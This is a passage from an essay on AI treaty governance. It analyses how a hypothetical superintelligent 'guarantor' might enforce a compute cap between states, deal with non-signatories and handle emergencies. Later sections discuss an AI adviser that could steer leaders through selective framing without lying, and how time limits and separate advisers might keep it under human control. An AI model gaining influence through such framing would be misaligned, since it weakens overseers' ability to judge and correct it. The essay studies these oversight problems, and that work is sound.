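A guarantor might have solved the dispute over timing, for instance by destroying a fixed share of the American bombs each time a group of Soviet mines came under inspection. A machine that both countries had helped build might also have eased Stalin's fear that a hostile majority would control the agency. But Stalin wanted his own bomb and had already ordered his scientists to build one, and many Americans thought their lead would last. Enforcement can't bring two sides to an agreement if each expects to do better without one.

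The present obstacles to an AI treaty are similarly mixed. Chatham House judged that the United States had no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home if it wanted to. It also judged that China couldn't accept verification that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An AI inspector that reported only whether a state was complying might resolve China's objection, but it wouldn't give the United States a reason to want a treaty.

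### Leaving C alone, or making it pay

Suppose A and B sign their compute treaty and C refuses. The guarantor could enforce the cap on A and B and leave C alone, which fits its mandate, but the treaty might not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without stopping anyone else, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A guarantor that kept to the text would then hold back the two most cautious states while C overtook them. A and B could avoid this with a clause that lifts the cap when an outsider gets close, but C's refusal would then restart their race.

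A guarantor can also make staying out expensive. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. Barrett and others partly credit the trade rules, though cheap substitutes and payments to poorer countries also helped.

In the ten-state example, a state gains a net 3.5 by staying out. Suppose each member that stops trading with an outsider reduces the outsider's payoff by 0.8. Five members can then impose a loss of 4, so a sixth state joins, which strengthens the threat against the remaining four until all ten have joined. Four members could impose a loss of only 3.2, so a trade penalty of this size works only once at least five states have signed.

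A and B would each be tempted to sell to C in secret, and a guarantor could stop them by enforcing the promise they had made to each other about their own exports. Formally, this is well within its mandate, and C remains free to refuse. But if A and B control nearly all advanced chips, C may feel that it has no real choice, which raises the earlier question of whether pressure can invalidate consent.

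### Buying a signature

A guarantor could instead help the members make C a better offer. If nine of the ten states have joined, persuading the last one to join would raise the total by 5.5. The nine would gain 1 each, and the tenth would lose 3.5, going from 9 to 5.5. If the nine each paid it 0.4, or 3.6 in all, everyone would be better off.

But the tenth state would end up with 9.1 and the others with 5.1 each. Every state would therefore want to sign last, and a guarantor known for arranging such payments would encourage states to wait. A and B could offer early signatories better terms or limit what latecomers receive, if they were prepared to lose C rather than exceed the limit. They could also weaken the cap until C accepted it, but a weak cap might do little good.

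Brokering fits the mandate as long as the parties choose the procedure and remain free to say no. But the guarantor would gain influence if it chose which offers to put forward. Many payments might be acceptable to both sides, and the one a trusted superintelligence suggested would probably become the obvious choice. The guarantor might also know C's lowest acceptable price from other work, and its clients would want it to use that knowledge.

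C may also refuse because it disagrees about the facts, which money can't resolve. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government would race towards superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill everyone, including its own people. On this view, a government that refused would be imagining something like a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If C thinks this way, it doesn't expect to benefit from other countries' restraint in the way the ten-state example assumes. The guarantor could show C the evidence, but if C distrusts the guarantor, it will see this advice as part of the pressure to agree.

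### Forcing C to comply

The guarantor's remaining option is to stop C's training runs by force. It would then be applying A and B's rule to a country that had rejected it, which would make it a policy-maker for C.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick offered a possible justification for using force against someone who hasn't consented. He imagined people without a government who hire protection agencies, one of which becomes dominant in its area. A few people prefer to enforce their own rights. Nozick asked whether the dominant agency could stop them without violating those rights, since they had never agreed to its authority.

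Nozick argued that anyone may resist being punished by an unreliable or unfair procedure. The agency's clients have this right, and the agency may use it on their behalf, so it can forbid independents to use risky methods of justice on them. But an independent who can no longer enforce his own rights is less well protected, so the agency has to compensate him, most simply by protecting him too. Nozick compared this to forbidding someone with epilepsy to drive. The ban may be justified, but those who benefit from it ought to compensate the person, for example by helping to pay for taxis.

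Applied to C, this would let A and B stop a training run that seriously endangered them, or have the guarantor stop it for them. They would have to compensate C for what it lost, perhaps with medical AI and the use of monitored chips. They would have no right to impose the rest of their treaty on C.

This is the best case for giving a guarantor some power over non-parties, but it requires judgments that A and B can't settle by agreeing with each other. Somebody has to decide how dangerous a run must be before others may forbid it, and how much C has lost. C could also use Nozick's argument against the guarantor. If C honestly thinks a superintelligent enforcer is the greater danger, it has the same right to forbid that enforcer. Nozick accepted that everyone has the right to stop unreliable procedures, but he pointed out that only the dominant agency is strong enough to act on its own view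 of which procedures are unreliable. That explains how the guarantor would prevail over C, but it doesn't show that the guarantor's estimate of the risk is right.

### How one draft treaty treats outsiders

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed published answer to these problems, the draft agreement with the cap of 10^24 operations. The draft uses almost every method described above.

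MIRI wants to attract non-members by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and help with monitoring costs. To put pressure on them, the coalition would ban imports of their AI services and sales to them of AI chips or chipmaking machines. MIRI thinks a coalition containing the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the most advanced chips. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

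According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members don't have to enforce the ban on non-members themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. These normally come after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council have failed. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government.

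*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow such action against a non-member for activities "in violation of" the draft's articles, even though the non-member never accepted them. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. This basis is contestable because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first.

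The draft also falls short of Nozick's requirement. Its members would have to compensate C for a justified ban even if C stayed out, but the draft gives C access to the chips only if C joins. The draft's executive council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but either the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own attack on C was wrong. A guarantor might judge such an attack more fairly than either government, whether or not it had any power to launch one.

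MIRI's team admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Its plan depends on leaders becoming much more afraid of superintelligence than they are now. That fear would reduce the pressure needed to get them to sign, but it would also make a mistaken attack on C more likely.

### When a member walks out

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and later left it. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 during a dispute over inspections, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day's notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which didn't stop the programme.

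The NPT's members never agreed on whether North Korea had left the treaty properly. A guarantor could have settled whether its notice was valid, but either way North Korea would have been free of the treaty within three months. It would also have kept its reactor and everything its scientists had learned.

MIRI's draft tries to prevent this. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions. The draft's commentary suggests stronger methods members could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

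These exit terms suit a guarantor better than using force against C, because the departing state accepted them when it joined. They also make joining a bigger decision. A government may try a treaty it has doubts about if it knows it can leave with its chips. If leaving means losing its AI industry, it has to be almost certain before it signs, because it could not expect an exception from a guarantor that never failed to collect the chips. A and B could make the first few years a trial period with an easier exit, but that would also appeal to a state that planned to cheat.

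### Threats in place of a treaty

If C still refuses, A and B can threaten it without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers will deter one another in this way. A state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. This arrangement doesn't require states to trust each other's promises or consent to anything.

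The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable, though. If C expects to gain 100 from a successful project that costs 20, it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 80% chance of succeeding. Its rivals also have to find the project in time, and C has to know which activities would provoke an attack. If C can't tell ordinary research from a forbidden bid for dominance, it may provoke an attack by accident or hide all its work to be safe.

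A guarantor could make such threats more precise, for example by announcing that it would disable only training runs above 10^26 operations. But it would be enforcing a rule that C had never accepted, which has the same problems as any other use of force. If A and B enforced the rule themselves, both would have to develop ways of destroying foreign data centres, and each would know that the other could use them against its own data centres.

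## What happens when an agreement is kept but proves inadequate?

Suppose A and B keep their treaty for ten years and the guarantor never finds a breach. The treaty could still fail to protect them. Its cap on computation may have been too high from the start, allowing a dangerous system. Or the cap may have been low enough at first but become too high as developers learned to do more with the same amount of computation. The disaster may also come from something the treaty doesn't mention, such as a plague that somebody designs with the help of a legal model.

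### Treaties that ask for little

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If nobody in A or B was planning a training run above 8 × 10^25 operations, a cap of 10^26 has no depth, even though the guarantor will report perfect compliance every year. If companies would otherwise have reached 10^27, the same cap cuts the largest run by 90%.

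Many well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Later treaties on nuclear and conventional forces in Europe went much deeper, but Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet system collapsed around the same time, so it's hard to say what the two sides would have built otherwise. They admit that this makes depth a crude measure. It would be cruder still for AI, since companies often don't know what they will train in three years.

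A guarantor might make deeper treaties possible, because deeper treaties are more tempting to break and a guarantor can impose larger penalties. Oil tankers provide some evidence for this. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. But the penalty wasn't the only change, because inspectors could also check compliance with the new rule in harbour.

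Stronger enforcement could also lead states to sign fewer agreements. Downs and colleagues think political leaders prefer penalties that prevent constant cheating but let them cheat when pressure at home becomes severe. Suppose A gains 3 from the cap in an ordinary year, but loses 40 from keeping it in a crisis, which happens one year in ten. If A can never break the cap, it can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.3 a year, so it won't sign. If it could break the cap in a crisis and pay a fine of 10, it could expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 a year. A would still gain if B's breaches reduced this by an average of 0.5 a year.

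A and B could write a priced escape of this kind into a trade agreement without much danger, but it suits a compute treaty badly because a single escape might produce a superintelligence. They might instead set a cap so high that neither expects to need an escape. The guarantor would make a demanding treaty easier to keep, but A and B would still have to want one. Adding members could make such a treaty harder to agree on. Downs and colleagues suggest that states may have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and an easy one with many, though they say they don't know whether this trade-off is real.

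### A cap that loses its force

The treaty caps the number of operations in a training run, but A and B care about what the finished model can do. If better algorithms triple the efficiency of training every year, a run at the cap three years after signing will achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have achieved at signing. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will match a run 216 times larger.

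Recent estimates leave the rate uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. The plausible range for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the gain over three years could be between about 6 and 256 times. Another estimate used the falling price of running freely available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the gain was about 3.2 times a year.

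The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. This estimate depends partly on how its author weighted each level. It also measures how quickly developers can catch up with a level already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first.

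The table shows how these rates would affect the treaty. The last column is based on the assumption that a dangerous system would have taken 10^28 operations with the methods available at signing.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | Cap needed by then to offset it | Time until the dangerous system fits under the original cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
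| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

An outdated cap on training computation can still slow AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued without a treaty and efficiency tripled each year, the largest runs would achieve 3,375 times as much after three years, compared with 27 times as much under the cap.

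The cap might also slow the gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that these gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put them at a factor of 22,000 over a decade, but for very small training runs they could be only a factor of 20. If many improvements help only in larger and larger runs, developers held at 10^26 operations would benefit from fewer of them. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer. Progress is hard to plan for when it comes in jumps like this.

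A and B could make the cap fall automatically, for instance by two-thirds every year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the largest legal run after three years would still achieve eight times what it could at signing. If efficiency only doubled each year, that run would achieve less than a third as much as at signing, and the treaty would be reversing progress that both states meant to keep.

The guarantor could measure the real rate and adjust the cap to match, but it would need a method of measurement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much more capable models became each year with a given amount of computation, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale. If the guarantor could choose the method, it would largely determine the cap. A and B could name a method in the treaty, such as a set of standard tests. But Developer D would then have a reason to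 hide any efficient technique it discovered, because revealing it would lower D's limit.

### Rivalry in cruisers

States can also compete in whatever the treaty leaves unrestricted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could have. It limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a navy could have as many cruisers as it liked. The navies began building cruisers up to these limits. Talks on restricting their numbers failed in 1927, and two years later the US Congress approved fifteen more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 cruisers with the largest guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. France and Italy didn't accept these limits.

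Downs and colleagues use the Washington treaty to show that demanding agreements tempt states to cheat. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were close to 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, though Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. A guarantor could have weighed every ship and stopped these violations, but the race to build cruisers would have gone ahead because it was legal.

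The A-B treaty has a similar gap. It limits how much computation a company uses to train a model, but a company can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation each time it runs. D could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then use 10^27 to run it on a single research problem. A and B could cap this too, though they would have to notice it in time and agree on a limit after D had built its business around it.

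### Changing the terms

Normally, both A and B would have to approve any change to their treaty. This prevents either from imposing new terms on the other, but it also lets whichever side benefits from an outdated clause keep it in place. If A's companies have the best algorithms after three years, A will do well under the old cap and can refuse B's request for a lower one. The guarantor must then enforce terms that one side no longer considers safe.

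Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list without the slower process of formal amendment. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The decision binds even those who voted against it. Members need an amendment to add a new chemical, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The original protocol of 1987 would have halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The treaty became much more demanding within five years, though cheaper substitutes made this easier.

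Two states can't outvote each other, so A and B would need somebody to break ties, and a guarantor that did so would be making policy. With more members, voting becomes possible, but a member might fear a permanent majority against it, as Stalin did. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for a joint project among democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

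That draft also sets only interim terms, and its members must agree on lasting ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. An expiry date forces the parties to review the terms, but the balance of power may have changed by then.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible. He warns, though, that states expecting a deal to end may race for a stronger position in the next talks, and the deal may unravel. A guarantor could prevent cheating until the last day, but it couldn't stop a state from legally stockpiling chips during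 the final year unless the treaty also limited chips.

International law has a further remedy in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Cullen O'Keefe reports in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019) that no state has relied on this rule successfully in court, and that there is no clear example of its success in diplomacy.

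B's argument under Article 62 would probably fail here too, because anyone negotiating a compute treaty today can foresee that algorithms will improve. Better algorithms also make the cap less effective without changing A's obligation to stay below 10^26 operations. Even if B won the argument, Article 62 would free it from the cap, but B wanted a lower cap.

### Leaving some decisions until later

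O'Keefe wrote *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* for people who want to make agreements now that will still work after advanced AI arrives. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, let alone which will occur, and even an outcome they correctly predict may be unlike anything they have experienced. He therefore recommends postponing some binding decisions until people know more, but setting limits on them now, and describes five legal tools for doing this.

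The simplest remedy is an option. B could pay A today for the right to lower both states' caps to 10^25 at any time in the next five years. B can then wait for better evidence, and A can't withdraw the offer. But B can only accept or decline the terms the two states wrote at the start, which may be wrong by the time B decides.

Some legal rules also release people from a contract when events have destroyed its basis. A builder doesn't have to finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. But a shipowner must still deliver wheat for the agreed price if war closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. These rules end obligations, so they have the same drawback as Article 62.

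The parties can also use a flexible standard, such as "best efforts". American courts enforce some of these promises and reject others as too vague. One court upheld a duty to market books with professional skill because the publishing industry had recognised practices. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract, because nothing showed how much effort was enough. A promise to "develop AI at a safe pace" would resemble the second case, because states have no established practice of safe development against which to judge compliance.

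A duty to renegotiate lets the parties write new terms once they understand the problem. O'Keefe notes that being obliged to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree, and that a side which has grown stronger can demand better terms. He suggests making the advantaged side pay heavily if the talks fail. If A gained 10 a year from leaving the cap alone but had to pay 12 for each year without a new agreement, it would want to settle. B would then have a reason to stall, particularly if it received the money, so A and B would have to set the fee carefully before they knew which of them would pay it.

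O'Keefe's last tool is to let a third party decide. Construction projects often have a board, usually of three neutral experts, that follows the work from the beginning and rules on disputes as they arise. Its rulings may be advisory, binding until another body reviews them, binding unless a party objects, or final. A and B could appoint a board with the power to lower the cap for six months while they negotiated. This would avoid the long deadlock that can occur when both must agree to an amendment, without giving anyone permanent control of the cap. The guarantor could supply the measurements and enforce the ruling, while people would still decide how much risk to accept.

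With all of these tools, flexible terms may favour whoever is strongest when they are applied. The tools' value depends on someone still being able to hold that party to the procedure.

### Deals that can't wait

Some agreements have to be made early. Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each state values a tenfold increase equally whether it starts from 1 unit or 1,000, it would value this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each state 5,000.

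A and B lose the chance to agree on sharing power as they learn who is ahead. On the same assumptions, a state with more than about a 92% chance of winning would rather gamble than accept half. A and B can therefore postpone a decision about next year's cap, but if they postpone one about sharing power, the one that is ahead may no longer want to share.

Moorhouse recognises that people making such deals may understand too little about what they are giving up. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. He proposes safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. Society could require people to show they understand a deal, restrict what they may do with the resources they gain, or limit how much they can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim.

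Even with such a limit, A and B would keep most of the benefit of a deal, which comes from making sure the loser isn't left with almost nothing. If they divided 10% of future resources evenly and left the rest to the winner, the winner would have 9,500 units and the loser about 500. Each state would value that gamble as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 without a deal. The guarantor would still have to collect 500 units from a state that had just become dominant, but it wouldn't need to judge whether the deal was wise.

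As another safeguard, the parties could agree that a future AI would cancel the deal if it found that they had made it foolishly, given what they could have known. They would rely on the AI to distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable gamble that one side lost. The loser would want to call it a bad decision, and a guarantor that could cancel deals on these grounds would have a lot of power over which deals survived.

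### Would small agreements become permanent?

There is an argument that agreements backed by a trustworthy guarantor would keep growing. A and B might start with a treaty on training runs, then make one on new weapons, then one on the resources of space. Each treaty would show that the guarantor works, and the means to enforce the next one would already exist. Competition consumes resources, so if everyone can accept some division of power, they should prefer to make it permanent rather than leave it open to challenge. On this view, a modest compute treaty could lead quite quickly to a comprehensive and permanent settlement.

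The argument is stronger than it may look, because only temporary choices come up for review. Suppose A and B renew their treaty every five years, and at each renewal there is a 5% chance that they make it permanent. After twenty renewals, the chance that they have done so is 64%.

But states often have good reasons to keep their options open. A may not know what its people will value in fifty years, or whether it can trust the AI advisers recommending a permanent deal. It can also expect a settlement to reflect the balance of power at signing, so if it hopes to be stronger later, it has a reason to wait. As the agreements become more comprehensive, a state that would do badly under the next one has more reason to leave the process or fight. The naval treaties and the ABM Treaty grew for a time and then collapsed, but they had no guarantor, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with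 one.

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. The paper suggests that perhaps almost nobody would create a lasting institution whose goal they couldn't later change. That reluctance would offer some protection against a permanent treaty, but a treaty that only its founders could change wouldn't help their descendants.

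They also describe how an institution could keep old instructions adequate by stopping the world from changing. A very cautious institution could prevent any new technology or idea that might create a situation its original values don't clearly cover. A guarantor with broad powers might likewise keep the compute cap useful by suppressing research into better algorithms. A and B could forbid this in the treaty. They could also tell the guarantor not to enforce any agreement that lacks an expiry date or a workable amendment procedure. But that rule would restrict what parties may agree to. For example, it would exclude a permanent promise between A and B never to wipe out the loser of their race.

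### A danger no agreement covers

While inspecting A's data centres, the guarantor finds a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the cap. It concludes that the model could help a small group create a new plague and puts the chance of an attack within a year at 20%. The treaty limits the size of training runs and doesn't mention disease.

The guarantor could say nothing. This is the option closest to its mandate, and A may have insisted on it. A accepted inspections because B would learn only whether A was keeping the treaty, and A might not admit an inspector that also reported whatever else it found. Silence requires no policy judgment from the guarantor, because A and B have already decided that secrecy matters more than hearing about unexpected dangers, though they may not have had a plague in mind.

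If the guarantor is allowed to give warnings, someone has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it gives one. Suppose it tracks 200 possible disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening in the next year. If it warns about all of them, around 198 won't happen, and leaders may stop listening. If it warns only when the chance reaches 20%, it will warn about none of them, although on average two will happen.

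Someone also has to decide whom to warn. If the guarantor tells B about the dangerous model, B might bomb the data centre or try to steal the model. A and B could require the guarantor to warn the state where the danger lies first, and the other state only if the first does nothing for 30 days. The guarantor would still have to judge how likely the danger was and whether the first state had done enough, but A and B would already have decided whom it should warn and when.

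A and B might ask the guarantor what to do about the plague. It could recommend a ban on models with certain biological skills, which would hurt D. It could also propose licences for the equipment needed to make viruses, which would burden B's drug companies, or a much lower cap on all training, which would hold back both countries. If each of these would prevent the attack, the guarantor would be choosing who bears the burden by recommending one of them, even if it didn't say so.

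A trusted adviser can have this influence without lying, because it chooses which options to describe, which risks to mention first and how to express its doubts. If A and B can't check its forecasts, they may adopt almost everything it suggests. They could still be in control, since the advice might be excellent. A better test of control is whether they can understand the case against a proposal and turn it down, rather than being frightened into accepting it.

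The guarantor would also have a conflict of interest if it recommended treaties that gave it more to enforce. A and B could take advice from separate AI systems, preferably several built by different developers, and forbid the guarantor to propose changes to its own powers. They could also score their advisers' forecasts, checking, for example, that about one in five of the events an adviser gives a 20% chance actually happen. But an adviser that forecasts elections and harvests well may not do as well on a kind of plague that has never existed.

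Advice may come too late if the danger is a few days away. A and B could agree beforehand on an emergency clause that lets the guarantor act without asking them. For example, the guarantor might switch off a group of chips for 14 days if it thought the work running on them could kill more than a million people. The chips would start again automatically unless both states extended the pause. The clause could also limit pauses to 30 days a year, so the guarantor couldn't keep a company closed by declaring one emergency after another.

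The Roman republic had a similar arrangement. In a crisis, its leading officials could name a dictator, who normally served for no more than six months. The office worked reasonably well for centuries before Sulla took it without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life. Building the time limit into the chips would protect A and B better than a promise would, as long as the guarantor couldn't alter the chips.

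A and B would still have to choose how likely an attack must be before the guarantor could act. As with penalties, this depends on how bad each mistake would be. A 0.5% chance of an attack would justify a pause that would prevent the plague if they think the plague would be 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary pause, but not if they think it would be 100 times worse. A and B can agree on a threshold, but they can't easily check the guarantor's estimate, and if the pause works, there will be no attack to show whether the estimate was right.

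They would also have to decide which dangers the clause covers. If they list plagues, attacks on power grids and escaped AI systems, the guarantor can't act against a danger nobody thought to list. If the clause covers "any catastrophe", the guarantor has to decide whether that includes a financial crash, or the election of a leader who has promised to leave the treaty.
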